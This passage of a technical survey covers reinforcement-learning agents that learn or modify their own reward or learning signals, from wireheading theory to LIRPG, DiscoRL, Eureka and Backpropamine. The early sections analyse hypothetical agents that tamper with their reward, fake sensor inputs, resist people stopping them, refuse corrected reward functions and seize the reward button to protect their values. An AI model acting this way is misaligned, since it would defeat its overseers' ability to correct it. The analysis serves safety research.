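The two zeros in the table have different causes. The robot that uses its present reward function rejects the offer because it predicts that accepting would make it idle, whereas the trial-and-error robot has no experience of the offer. If the trial-and-error robot explores at random and accepts by chance on one step in a hundred, the probability that it gets through 500 steps without accepting is below 1%. Once it accepts, every action brings a reward of 10, so it has no incentive to resume cleaning.

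Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of the first two results. Their "hedonistic" agent evaluates the future by its future reward function, and no policy is better for it than switching to a function that always gives the maximum reward. Their "realistic" agent evaluates the future by its present function and foresees how a change would alter its behaviour. It makes only harmless changes, in the sense that any policy it adopts continues to do as well by the original function in the situations the agent actually reaches.

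This result depends on the agent foreseeing that a new reward function would change its later choices. A robot could judge outcomes by its present reward function but assume that its choices would never change. It would then expect to keep cleaning whether or not it accepted the new function. Both options would be worth 10 to it, so it would have no reason to prefer either and might accept.

The proofs assume that the agent can plan perfectly, that it knows exactly what each modification would do to it, and that modifications do not affect its beliefs about the world. These are strong assumptions, but the hedonistic and realistic agents have the same power to modify themselves and differ only in the rule they use to evaluate the future. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the realistic agent performs well nearly by definition. They identify the rule a designer needs but do not show how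 to train an agent that follows it.

The result also does not rule out the delusion box. A chess program with the realistic rule would not rewrite its reward function, but it could rewrite the chessboard program to report a win. If its current reward function counts reported wins, this plan scores very well.

### Reward as evidence about the goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent could never establish that its reward is a message about something else, such as a clean room, even if its designer meant it that way. The agent observes the reward and has to work out what causes it. One hypothesis is that clean rooms cause reward, and another is that whatever makes the reward device send a high number causes reward. Both hypotheses fit every observation as long as the device works properly.

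The agent could test these hypotheses by making the device send a high number while the room is dirty. It would then receive a high reward, as the hypothesis about the device predicts. The designer may object that this was never the goal, but the objection does not change the reward. No observation can refute the idea that sending the number was what satisfied the designer.

Cohen and colleagues need several further assumptions to conclude that the agent will seize control of its reward. The agent must form hypotheses at least as well as a person does and plan rationally under uncertainty. It must not start with a strong bias against the hypothesis about the device, and it must be able to test that hypothesis without giving up much. It must also have enough options to find a way of intervening and enough skill to overcome people who try to stop it.

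The conclusion that the agent would want to intervene depends mainly on the assumption about bias and the premise that the agent learns its goal from reward. The assumption about bias may fail in a narrow setting. For a program that has only seen chess positions, "winning causes reward" might be much simpler than any hypothesis about the computer it runs on. But an agent that works in the physical world already has to understand machines, so it is harder to see why it would rule out such a hypothesis.

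How much an agent loses by testing depends on how far ahead it plans. A three-step test takes up a negligible part of a 1,000-step horizon, but most of a five-step one. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider short-sightedness as one remedy, along with imitation of people and aversion to risk, though they have concerns about each. A short horizon would also rule out much of the long-term work people might want such an agent to do.

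### Turner's reply

All of these arguments about wireheading concern agents that plan to obtain reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denies that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents. A later note restricts the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the world. One of the simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the policy as follows:

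Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the adjustable parameters of the policy, α is the step size and R is the reward that followed the action. The last term is the change in the parameters that most increases the log-probability of taking action a in situation s. R controls how far the parameters move. The rule does not require the policy to represent R or prefer it to anything else. Only actions the agent took contribute to the change.

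Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later finds out how the button works, it has no particular reason to plan to press it, because nothing in its training has strengthened such plans. If it has come to care about tidying, it also has a reason not to press, because it can foresee that pressing would turn it into a robot that presses buttons. It would then evaluate the button much as the realistic agent does, but by a goal it acquired in training, which may differ from the reward function its designers wrote.

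Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that their conditions do not hold in practice, because the learner must try everything often enough to discover its value, and a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. If the conditions did hold, a learner would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug, for example, because it would already have discovered the drug's value.

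Another objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner points out that if reward always accompanies reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for agents that seek reward, the goal or red things. Evolution selected for reproductive success and produced animals that mostly pursue other things. This is a good reply to the claim that reward-seeking must follow, but it does not show that reward-seeking is unlikely, because such training does not favour seeking the goal over seeking reward either.

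Some kinds of training can distinguish an interest in reward from a liking for things that often accompany it. If an agent must play a series of unfamiliar video games, with only a few attempts at each, it can succeed only by working out what raises the score in the current game. An interest in whatever raises the score will carry over to the next game, unlike a fixed liking for coins or red objects. Turner grants that a broad range of tasks may strengthen thinking about reward, and that he has not analysed agents that begin as pretrained language models. He also accepts that AIXI would wirehead and that some people care about reward for its own sake.

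Turner's argument and the table agree that the trial-and-error robot has no direct reason to accept the offer, though an accident early in training could give it one. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. His colleague Quintin Pope notes in the essay that an agent that doesn't seek reward might still take over the button later to stop anyone from changing its values.

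### Designs that keep the present goal

Several researchers have proposed building the realistic rule into an agent. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call their version current-RF (reward function) optimization. The agent predicts the results of each plan and scores them with its current reward function, so installing a function that gives higher rewards does not by itself raise a plan's score.

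This still leaves the problem of false inputs. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard suggests calculating reward from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. If the robot covers its camera with a picture of a clean room, its model should still contain a dirty room with a picture in front of the camera, and the reward should stay low. The method needs an accurate model. Hibbard responds that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading, like a person who tries to dry their hair with a pistol. But a model can be good enough for everyday work and still be wrong in the few places where an error would raise the reward, and a search for high-scoring plans would tend to find those places.

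In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy surveyed proposed solutions to wireheading and concluded that the problem remains unsolved for self-improving agents above a certain level of ability.

Even if these designs worked, the agent would preserve mistakes in its function along with its goals. Suppose the cleaning robot breaks things, and its designers offer it a function that also penalises breakages. With the new function, it would clean more carefully and get only 80% as much done. Under its present function, accepting the change scores 8 and refusing scores 10, so it refuses. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems that remain open for realistic agents. They add that such an agent may also stop itself from learning better values, or from exploring, if either would lower its expected score.

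An agent's resistance to correction matters more if its original goal is likely to be wrong. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that people's preferences are too complex to write down, and that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. They note that most known cases of agents exploiting a faulty objective have been harmless, and that people could typically fix the problem by changing the objective. An agent that protects its current reward function would prevent that fix.

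### What a stable self-regulating agent would need

Because of the regress of outer objectives, an agent that adjusts its own reward function still needs a criterion that it cannot adjust. It could accept only the changes that it expects to improve its performance on that criterion. The reward function could still change under this rule. For example, if the criterion for the bird in the corridors were the number of worms it ate, the bird would have reason to adopt the novelty bonus. Such changes are useful to agents with limitations, though not to the perfect planners in the theorems.

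Limited agents are also bad at predicting what a change will do to them. The bird's planner could not remember where it had just looked, so it could hardly have foreseen the benefit of the bonus. An agent like this would have to try out a new reward function for a while and then check the criterion. It could not use the new function to decide whether to restore the old one, because the cleaning robot, once it gets 10 for everything, would see no reason to go back. The old function would have to return automatically unless the trial had gone well.

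The criterion also needs evidence that the agent cannot easily fake. If it counts reported wins or readings from a single sensor, the agent could falsify those inputs to satisfy the criterion, just as it could use a delusion box to obtain reward. The prediction error, δ, needs similar protection. An agent could safely vary its reward, and perhaps its step size within limits, provided that δ can still fall to zero when a forecast is right and below zero when the forecast is too high. Otherwise the agent could make a worthless situation seem more valuable at every visit, as in Redish's model, and the higher value would not be evidence of any benefit.

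The hardest requirement is that people can correct the agent's criterion when it is wrong. An agent that judges every proposed change by its present criterion will resist correction, and one that accepts any new criterion may give itself one that is easy to satisfy. A correctable agent would have to accept changes from the right people through the right procedure, without gaining anything by imitating or manipulating those people. None of these theories provides a reward function with that property.

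## Simulated agents that learn their own reward function

Several research groups have built simulated agents whose reward function is found by search or training, usually with a task score as the outer objective. These agents are much more limited than the ideal planners in the theorems, so they are a good test of the claim that a learned reward can compensate for a learner's limitations.

### A reward for opening boxes

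Singh and colleagues placed a simulated animal in a 6 × 6 grid that barriers divided into four rooms. Two of the four corners had boxes, which gave six possible layouts, and the layout stayed the same throughout an animal's life. To get food, the animal had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, while the box was half-open. After that, the food escaped, and the open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness was the number of meals in a lifetime.

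The animal used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. Its reward could depend on whether it had just eaten and on whether each box was closed, half-open or open, but not on where the animal was. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, each over 200 simulated lives, and also varied the animal's learning step size and rate of exploration.

They ran the search under two conditions. In one, the animal lived for 10,000 steps and every closed box held food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best reward functions found were these:

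| Situation | Food throughout life | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

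Eating earned the highest reward in both conditions. Both functions also favoured the half-open state, which the animal could produce only by opening a box. When food was always available, opening a box earned 0.1 or 0.2. When food came late, opening a box earned −0.01, still better than the −0.05 for any other step taken while hungry.

This difference of 0.04 changed what the animal learned in the first half of its life. The best function that distinguished only between eating and not eating gave −0.01 on every step until food appeared, so the animal had no reason to prefer the corners with boxes. An animal with the better function spent those 10,000 steps learning the way to its boxes and opening them repeatedly, so it was prepared when food appeared.

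The table also shows why the successful animals ran back and forth between the two boxes. An open box took 10 steps on average to close, and the trip to the other box was usually shorter, so an animal that kept moving ate more than one that waited. Animals rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box. The researchers had chosen the closing probability to make running worthwhile, so the search recovered a strategy they had built into the world. Animals with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't spend enough time eating.

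Some of the reward values have more to do with how the animal learns than with the boxes. Its value estimates started near 0, so a small penalty for hunger (−0.05) made every untried action look better than the ones it had tried, and the animal explored more. Among functions that rewarded only eating, those without this penalty did much worse. The penalty could be there mainly to offset the starting values, though an observer might take it for a dislike of hunger.

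In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) had already put an inherited source of reward inside simulated agents, without an explicit fitness score. They asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that each agent inherited the initial weights of two neural networks. The evaluation network evaluated the agent's situation, and the action network selected its actions. Populations with both learning and evolution were better at surviving to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of them.

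Even without a score, researchers set the rules of the world, such as the birth and hazard functions for the simulated prey and predators in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025). The search for the best reward function may also never finish. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* points out that when all the agents in a population are learning, each agent's environment keeps changing, and so does the best reward function.

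### How LIRPG learns a reward

Testing whole reward functions one at a time is slow, and it becomes impractical when the function is a neural network with many thousands of parameters. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) introduced LIRPG, a method that instead calculates how a small change in the reward function would have altered the agent's last learning step, and whether that change to the step would have raised the task score.

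The agent has two sets of parameters. Those of the policy are θ, and those of the intrinsic reward function are η. The policy learns from the sum of the extrinsic reward and the intrinsic reward, with the intrinsic part multiplied by a weight λ. After an action a in situation s, the policy changes as follows:

θ′ = θ + α × G(ex+in) × ∇θ log π(a|s)

This is the REINFORCE rule, with G(ex+in), the discounted sum of both rewards from that step onwards, in place of R.

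The reward function has another goal, which is to increase J(ex), the extrinsic reward the agent can expect. The parameters η have no direct effect on J(ex), since the task score ignores them. They affect it only by changing θ′, so the chain rule of calculus splits the slope into two factors:

∇η J(ex) = ∇θ′ J(ex) × ∇η θ′

The second factor is how much the new policy parameters would change if η changed. In the update rule for θ′, the old parameters θ and the extrinsic reward don't depend on η. Only the intrinsic part of G does, which leaves

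∇η θ′ = α × λ × [sum over later steps k of γ^k × ∇η r(in)] × ∇θ log π(a|s)

Here r(in) is the intrinsic reward k steps after the action. The sum appears because a reward late in an episode also affects the policy update for earlier actions.

The first factor is how much the expected score would change if the new policy parameters changed. Estimating it properly would take a fresh episode with the new policy. To save time, LIRPG reuses the old episode and corrects for the slightly different probabilities the new policy would have given each action. It then multiplies the two factors to get the meta-gradient and moves η a small step, of size β, in that direction.

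Suppose an agent faces one situation with two actions, A and B, and the extrinsic reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The policy chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so the choice is initially 50/50. The policy learns only from an intrinsic reward, which is η for A and 0 for B. Both step sizes are 1.

The expected intrinsic reward under the policy is pη, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)η, which is 0.25η at the start. After one step, θ′ is 0.25η, so each unit of η adds 0.25 to θ′. The chance of A, and with it the expected extrinsic reward, rises with θ′ at a rate of p(1 − p), which is also 0.25 when η is 0. The meta-gradient is the product of these two rates, 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

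Since η is 0 in the first round, the policy doesn't move at all. The meta-gradient is still positive because it measures what a slightly larger η would have done. The next rounds go like this, using exact averages where a real agent would have to estimate from samples:

| Round | η during the policy's step | Chance of A after the step | η after its own step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.063 |
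| 2 | 0.063 | 50.4% | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 51.2% | 0.187 |
| 4 | 0.187 | 52.3% | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.547 | 66.3% | 0.599 |

The policy shifts toward A without receiving the extrinsic reward, but that reward determined the sign of the meta-gradient. If the score had favoured B, the first meta-gradient would have been −0.0625, and η would have become a penalty for choosing A.

The parameter η also differs from a learned value estimate, which moves towards the reward that follows an action. η changes according to how much changing it would improve the policy, so it grows more slowly once the policy nearly always chooses A, because increasing it further then makes little difference.

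### LIRPG in games and simulated robots

Zheng, Oh and Singh first tested LIRPG on 15 Atari video games. The reward function was a neural network that took in the last four screen images and gave each possible action a reward between −1 and 1. Both agents learned with a method called A2C, but the comparison agent's only reward was the game score. The agent with the learned reward did better on all 15 games, and by more than ten percent on 9 of them.

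These gains are probably somewhat inflated. For each game, the researchers tried 24 combinations of two settings for the learned reward and plotted the best results, while the comparison agent kept its default settings. They also chose games on which A2C did well but could still improve.

A second comparison tested the learned reward against a much simpler "live bonus", a small constant reward for every step the agent survives. An agent with this bonus tends to play longer and so has more chances to score. The learned reward outperformed the live bonus on every game except *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*. For most actions, the learned reward also varied during play, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain buttons.

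The robot experiments give better evidence. Zheng and colleagues used five simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, and made the task harder by giving the extrinsic reward only once every 20 steps. They tuned the live bonus for each body but not the learned reward. Adding the learned reward improved performance with four of the bodies and reduced it with the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant.

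They then trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, as in the two-action example. In three of the five tasks, the policy did about as well as one trained on both rewards. It did worse with Hopper and better with HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. A live bonus alone would have failed completely, since it doesn't reward moving forward, so the learned reward must have contained a good deal of information about the task. The learned reward also came at every step, and some of its advantage may come from splitting a delayed reward into more useful portions.

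LIRPG looks only one policy update ahead. A reward for exploring an unfamiliar place might not improve the score until many episodes later, so the method would have trouble finding it.

### Rewards learned across whole lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, extended the method to an agent's whole life, which in their experiments consists of many episodes. At the start of each life, the agent gets a new task and a random policy, and only the reward function carries over from earlier lives. The outer objective is the total extrinsic reward over a life, so this is the optimal reward problem with gradient-based optimization instead of the exhaustive search.

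The reward function is a recurrent neural network, so it has a memory. At each step, it produces an intrinsic reward based on the agent's life so far, including the extrinsic rewards. The policy learns only from the intrinsic reward. Tracing the meta-gradient through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so the researchers trace it through a few and use a separate network to estimate the extrinsic reward the agent will receive in the rest of its life.

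Their first task, Empty Rooms, has an invisible goal that stays in one place for the agent's lifetime of 200 episodes. The best plan is to search systematically until the goal turns up and then go straight to it in every later episode. The learned reward produced roughly this behaviour by encouraging visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and after that encouraging only going to the goal.

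The comparison agents received hand-designed exploration bonuses. A count-based bonus shrinks as the agent visits the same place more often. A curiosity bonus called ICM rewards the agent for failing to predict the results of its actions. Both encouraged exploration, but they also interfered once the agent had found the goal, because unvisited corners still earned a bonus. The learned reward could stop encouraging exploration earlier because the reward network had been trained on many lifetimes in which there was only one goal.

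That experience also makes the comparison uneven, because the designed bonuses started every life with no information from previous ones, while the learned reward had been trained at length on the same kind of task. The experiment shows that a reward function can store such information, but it doesn't show that learning the function is a more efficient way to solve Empty Rooms.

Another task had three objects whose rewards changed from life to life. Object B was always bad, C was always mildly good, and A could be very good or very bad. In one life, A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1. Under the learned reward, the agent went to A in the first episode, C in the second, and A from the third on. An ordinary policy can carry a discovery from one episode to the next only by slow learning, so the reward function acted as the agent's memory between episodes.

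When the researchers swapped the rewards of A and C every 250 episodes, the learned reward began to discourage the agent's current preference a few episodes before each swap. The policy became less certain, and the agent recovered quickly after the change. In the equation for δ, such a reward can make a step look worse than expected before anything has gone wrong in the environment.

The network's memory was essential. A version that used only the current step did badly, probably because it could not tell whether the agent had already found the goal. Judging the reward function by single episodes instead of the whole life also hurt performance in the tasks with objects. Trying object A is risky, but a bad episode can still be worthwhile if the agent learns to avoid A for the rest of its life.

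Zheng and colleagues also gave the learned reward to agents it had not been trained with. In one test, they reversed the agent's controls, so that "left" moved it right and "up" moved it down. In another, they added four diagonal moves. The reward still helped, because it depended on where the agent ended up rather than which action it took. It also worked for agents that used Q-learning, although it had been trained with a different method.

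RL², a recurrent network that carries a complete policy over to the next life, outperformed the learned reward on the original tasks. Its agents already knew how to move around the grid, whereas an agent with only a learned reward had to start from random movements. But when the controls were reversed, RL² did poorly. A learned reward function specifies which results to seek but takes time to have any effect, so it is most useful when a new agent must reach familiar goals by unfamiliar means. All these tests took place in small grid worlds, and the goals stayed the same.

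Other researchers have varied how much of the reward the designer specifies and how much is learned. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several such methods. Hu and colleagues (2020) start with a human-designed bonus and learn how much weight to give it, because people's hints can be misleading. Gupta and colleagues (2023) learn a reward function that combines the designer's hints with the task reward. A design from 2024 uses two learners, one that acts and one that gives it extra rewards, and the second learns by trial and error from how well the first does at the task. Each of these methods still uses the task reward to evaluate the extra reward.

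### Learning the whole update rule

Besides the reward function, human designers supply the rest of the equation for δ and the rule that turns δ into a change of policy. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes LPG, a method for learning these parts too. LPG found a form of bootstrapping, in which an agent uses its later predictions to correct its earlier ones, much as γV(next) helps to correct V(now). Although LPG learned its rule only in toy environments, the rule could also train agents on Atari games.

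Junhyuk Oh, Iurii Kemaev and colleagues (2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale and published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. Each agent has a policy and several predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance. A second neural network, the meta-network, takes in a short stretch of the agent's actions, predictions and rewards and produces targets. The agent then adjusts its policy and predictions towards these targets.

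The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. A large population of agents learns from it in many environments at once, and the researchers use a meta-gradient to find changes to its parameters that would have improved the agents' scores. The chain rule is the same as in LIRPG, with the meta-network's parameters in place of η.

In the equation for δ, LIRPG learns part of r and leaves the rest to a standard algorithm. DiscoRL instead takes r from the environment and learns how to use it, so the reward hasn't moved into the agent. DiscoRL's closest equivalent to a dopamine-like signal is the gap between the targets and the agent's current outputs. That gap drives learning, and training determined how the meta-network computes the targets.

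According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, the version of the rule trained on 57 Atari games reached an interquartile mean score (the average over the middle half of the results) of 13.86 on those games, higher than any published rule designed by people. Because the rule had learned from those games, its performance on others is more informative. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games it had not seen, and came third on the leaderboard of a competition for the dungeon game *NetHack*.

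A second version, Disco103, was trained on 103 environments and did better on nearly everything except Atari, where the two versions performed about equally. Training it took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores. According to the same notes, people still designed the agent's architecture, some of its predictions and the general form of the update, and the strongest evidence comes from game-like environments with a fixed list of actions.

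Some of DiscoRL's learned predictions rose just before large rewards, and some carried information about how uncertain the policy would soon be. An ordinary value function doesn't represent that uncertainty. DiscoRL's training used no biological data, yet it produced signals other than value and prediction error. An animal's brain might also use other signals, though DiscoRL is no evidence that it does.

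Researchers outside the original team have begun to test the rule. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compared Disco103 with a standard rule called MAPPO in tasks where an agent's partners learn at the same time. The two rules behaved differently, and the difference persisted in a set of 432 runs with different learning rates and exploration settings. The paper attributes the difference to the discovered rule itself. Training an update rule on single agents may therefore produce behaviors that appear only when several agents learn together.

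*GREMLIN* (2026) tested whether the training needs human-designed games by applying DiscoRL's method to sixteen environments made from neural networks with random parameters. The resulting rule did better than an untrained one on all 26 test games, but an untrained rule is a weak baseline, and it is unclear whether longer training would produce a competitive rule. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that comparisons between methods are scarce.

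### Reward functions written by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have also asked language models to write reward functions as computer code. The best-known system is Eureka, which *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes in its survey of robot learning. Eureka gives a language model the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model writes several reward functions, a separate learner trains with each, and the model uses a summary of the training results to write improved versions. The final reward function did better than one written by a human expert on 83% of 29 robot tasks.

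*EvoNav* (2026) uses a similar cycle for robots that navigate crowds. The researchers supply the measures of success, the constraints and a simple starting reward. The language model proposes variants, receives their scores and rewrites the code to fix specific weaknesses.

This is again the nested search of the optimal reward problem, but with far better guesses than the 54,000 functions in the boxes experiment. For instance, a language model can suggest that a robot hand should hold a pen gently, without many failed lifetimes of trial and error. The functions are also readable, unlike the reward network in LIRPG, which is hard to inspect. However, *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes that methods like Eureka still need many complete training runs, with thousands of updates after each proposal from the language model.

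Eureka does not move closer to self-regulated reward. A machine writes the reward function instead of a person, but that machine is separate from the agent that learns from it. The robot has no more influence over its reward than it would if an engineer had written the code.

### Why these agents don't control their reward

LIRPG puts the reward function inside the agent and, unlike the boxes experiment, lets experience shape it during the agent's life. But the policy does not control this process. Each policy update treats the reward function's parameters, η, as fixed, so it doesn't favour actions that would make the function give higher rewards later. Actions still affect η indirectly by producing the episodes used to update it, but those updates change η only in the direction estimated to raise the extrinsic score.

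An agent has a little more room to influence the lifetime-learned reward, because the function responds to the agent's history. In Empty Rooms, finding the goal ends the rewards for exploration, so a policy that maximised intrinsic reward over its whole life might get more by delaying that discovery. The policies in the experiment maximised intrinsic reward only within each episode, so this incentive did not apply to them. Training would penalise a reward function that allowed this strategy, but only if the agents discovered it during training.

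These agents also depend on an outside score more than they may appear to. Belikov defines intrinsic reward as reward computed only from what an agent observes during its lifetime, and a learned reward can meet that definition while still depending on a score. In the robot tasks, some policies learned from intrinsic reward alone, but the reward function was still trained on the task's reward throughout. In Empty Rooms, the reward function needed no further training when it was used to train new agents, but it still took in the extrinsic reward to detect when they had found the goal.

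The animals with boxes learned without their fitness score, using a reward function that stayed the same throughout their lives. But that function gave its highest reward for eating, which was exactly what the score counted. A harder test would be to fix a learned reward function, withhold the score from it, and check whether a new agent still does well in a task where the original goal looks different.

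## Simulated agents that control their own learning signal or bodily state

The agents that learned a reward function could not control how it changed. Among other simulated agents, some control when and how strongly they learn, and others control a bodily state from which a fixed formula calculates their reward.

### A network that rewrites its own connections

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. An outside training program usually sets the weights, which then stay constant while the network is in use. A brain's connections change throughout life, and dopamine influences how much. In *Backpropamine*, Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020) gave artificial networks a simple form of control over how much their own connections change.

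In Backpropamine, the connection from unit i to unit j has a fixed part, w, and a changeable part, Hebb. Unit j computes its output, x, from the outputs of the units that feed into it:

x_j(t) = tanh( Σ_i [w_ij + α_ij × Hebb_ij(t)] × x_i(t − 1) )

The function tanh keeps the output between −1 and 1, and α sets how much the changeable part contributes. After each step, the changeable part follows this rule:

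Hebb_ij(t + 1) = Clip( Hebb_ij(t) + M(t) × x_i(t − 1) × x_j(t) )

If M were a constant, this would be Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between units that are active together. Clip limits values to the range from −1 to 1. M(t), the dopamine-like signal, is one of the network's own outputs. When M is 0, nothing changes, however active the units are. A negative M reverses the direction of the change.

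Suppose w is 0.2, α is 0.5, Hebb is 0 and both units have an output of 0.8, so the product of their outputs is 0.64. If M is 0.5, Hebb rises to 0.32 and the total strength of the connection rises from 0.2 to 0.36. If M is −0.5 instead, the strength falls to 0.04.

A second version lets M act on activity that is already over. Each connection keeps a fading trace, E, of recent joint activity, and M multiplies this trace instead of the latest product:

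E_ij(t + 1) = (1 − η) × E_ij(t) + η × x_i(t − 1) × x_j(t)

With η at 0.5, the activity in the example leaves a trace of 0.32, which fades to 0.16 and then 0.08 if the units become inactive. A reward that arrives slightly late can therefore still affect the connections that led to it. Miconi and colleagues modelled this version on experiments in which dopamine acted on activity that had occurred up to about a second earlier.

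The changeable parts start every episode at 0. Between episodes, gradient descent adjusts w, α and the weights that produce M to improve performance over whole episodes. Like the meta-gradients that train a reward function, these adjustments account for how the network learns during each episode.

In the first task, which resembled an animal experiment, the network was shown pairs of cues from a set of four and had to report whether each pair included a target cue. It could identify the target only from its rewards, 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, over about 15 trials. The cues were new random patterns in every episode. Networks with either version of M learned the task, but networks with fixed weights and networks with changeable connections but no M both failed.

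The second task was a 9 × 9 maze with an invisible reward that stayed in one place throughout each 200-step episode. Each time the network found the reward, the simulation moved the network to a random square, so remembering the reward's location helped. Networks with M again collected more reward than those without it.

The third task, predicting the next word in a text, gave much smaller gains. The measure was perplexity, where a score of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. An ordinary network scored 104.26. Changeable connections lowered this to 103.80, and control by M lowered it to 102.65, or 102.48 with the fading trace. All four networks had the same number of trainable parameters, so the improvement of about 1% from M is probably real but small. A larger model with both changeable connections and M scored 61.44, compared with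 62.48 for a model with neither, so this result cannot separate their effects.

M can take any value that training finds useful, and it does not have to track the prediction error δ. Two features prevent the runaway learning seen in Redish's model of addiction, where the drug's contribution to the error never went away. Clip limits how far any connection can change, and the outer training removes patterns of M that lead to poor scores. M is also not a reward, so a high M does not in itself improve the network's score. In the cue and maze tasks, the environment supplied the reward, which served both as an input to the network and as the measure for the outer training.

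Researchers had already used simulated evolution to produce networks with this kind of control. In *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-Based Scenarios* (2008), Soltoggio and colleagues evolved small networks to find rewards in T-shaped mazes. Evolution could add units that strengthened or weakened learning elsewhere in the network, and networks with access to such units learned better. This early work was limited to small networks because evolution finds improvements by trying random changes. Miconi and colleagues used gradient descent instead, which allowed them to train networks with millions of parameters.

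A simulation can also include dopamine without giving the network any control over it. *From Spontaneous Ignitions to Sensorimotor Cell Assemblies via Dopamine* (Griffin, Mattera and colleagues, 2026) models how infants acquire hand movements, using simulated neurons in six areas of the brain. The network first learned to link each movement with the feeling it produces. Random noise then set off these movements, and the researchers applied a dopamine-like signal after the ones they had designated as successful. As one would expect of dopamine, the signal made the circuits for those movements grow, and the network produced them more often.

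### Several signals for several settings

Backpropamine has one kind of signal, whereas the brain has several chemicals that influence many neurons at once. In *Metalearning and Neuromodulation* (2002), Kenji Doya proposed that four of these chemicals correspond to four quantities in reinforcement learning.

| Chemical | Quantity | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error, δ | The preceding situation or action gains value |
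| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Distant rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Choices become less random |
| Acetylcholine | Step size | New experience replaces old estimates faster |

These settings can change behaviour a great deal even when the reward stays the same. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or 10 after ten steps. With γ at 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, so the agent should wait. With γ at 0.5, it is worth only about 0.01. Under a common rule for random choice, the agent picks the better of two actions with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in their values. If Δ is 1, it picks the better action 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5. A low β is useful in a new place, where the estimates are unreliable, but in a familiar one it makes the agent pick worse actions for little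 benefit.

In *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Nicolas Schweighofer and Doya simulated an agent that adjusts such settings itself. The agent makes small random changes to them and compares its recent average reward with its longer-term average. If recent reward is higher, the agent moves the settings in the direction of the random change, and if it is lower, the agent moves them the other way. The method found suitable settings in a simple decision task and a control task, and adjusted them when the environment changed.

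Using average reward as the criterion matters most for adjusting γ. An agent that chose γ by its own expected discounted total would always prefer a higher value, because a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9 and to 100 when it is 0.99, even if the agent's behavior stays the same. An agent that adjusts γ therefore needs a criterion that doesn't depend on γ.

The mapping is a hypothesis about four very complicated chemical systems, and a successful simulation shows only that the scheme can work. Luciw, Kompella and colleagues (2013), in *An intrinsic value system for developing multiple invariant representations*, draw the parallels differently, comparing neuromodulators with the processes that keep an agent engaged in one activity or make it switch to another. Their agent gets an intrinsic reward for progress in learning to represent what it sees. It stays in its current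 setting while it expects faster progress there than elsewhere, and leaves when it has learned what it can. In tests with artificial images and a humanoid robot, the agent usually learned the easiest representations first. The agent thus regulates its own exploration, although the designers specified the available settings and the formula for progress.

### Fast learning inside a network's activity

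A network can also learn quickly without changing its weights. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* using a recurrent network, which carries information forward in its activity. At each step the network received its latest observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. A standard algorithm slowly adjusted the weights over many related tasks, using a prediction error that stood for dopamine. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new tasks of the same kind.

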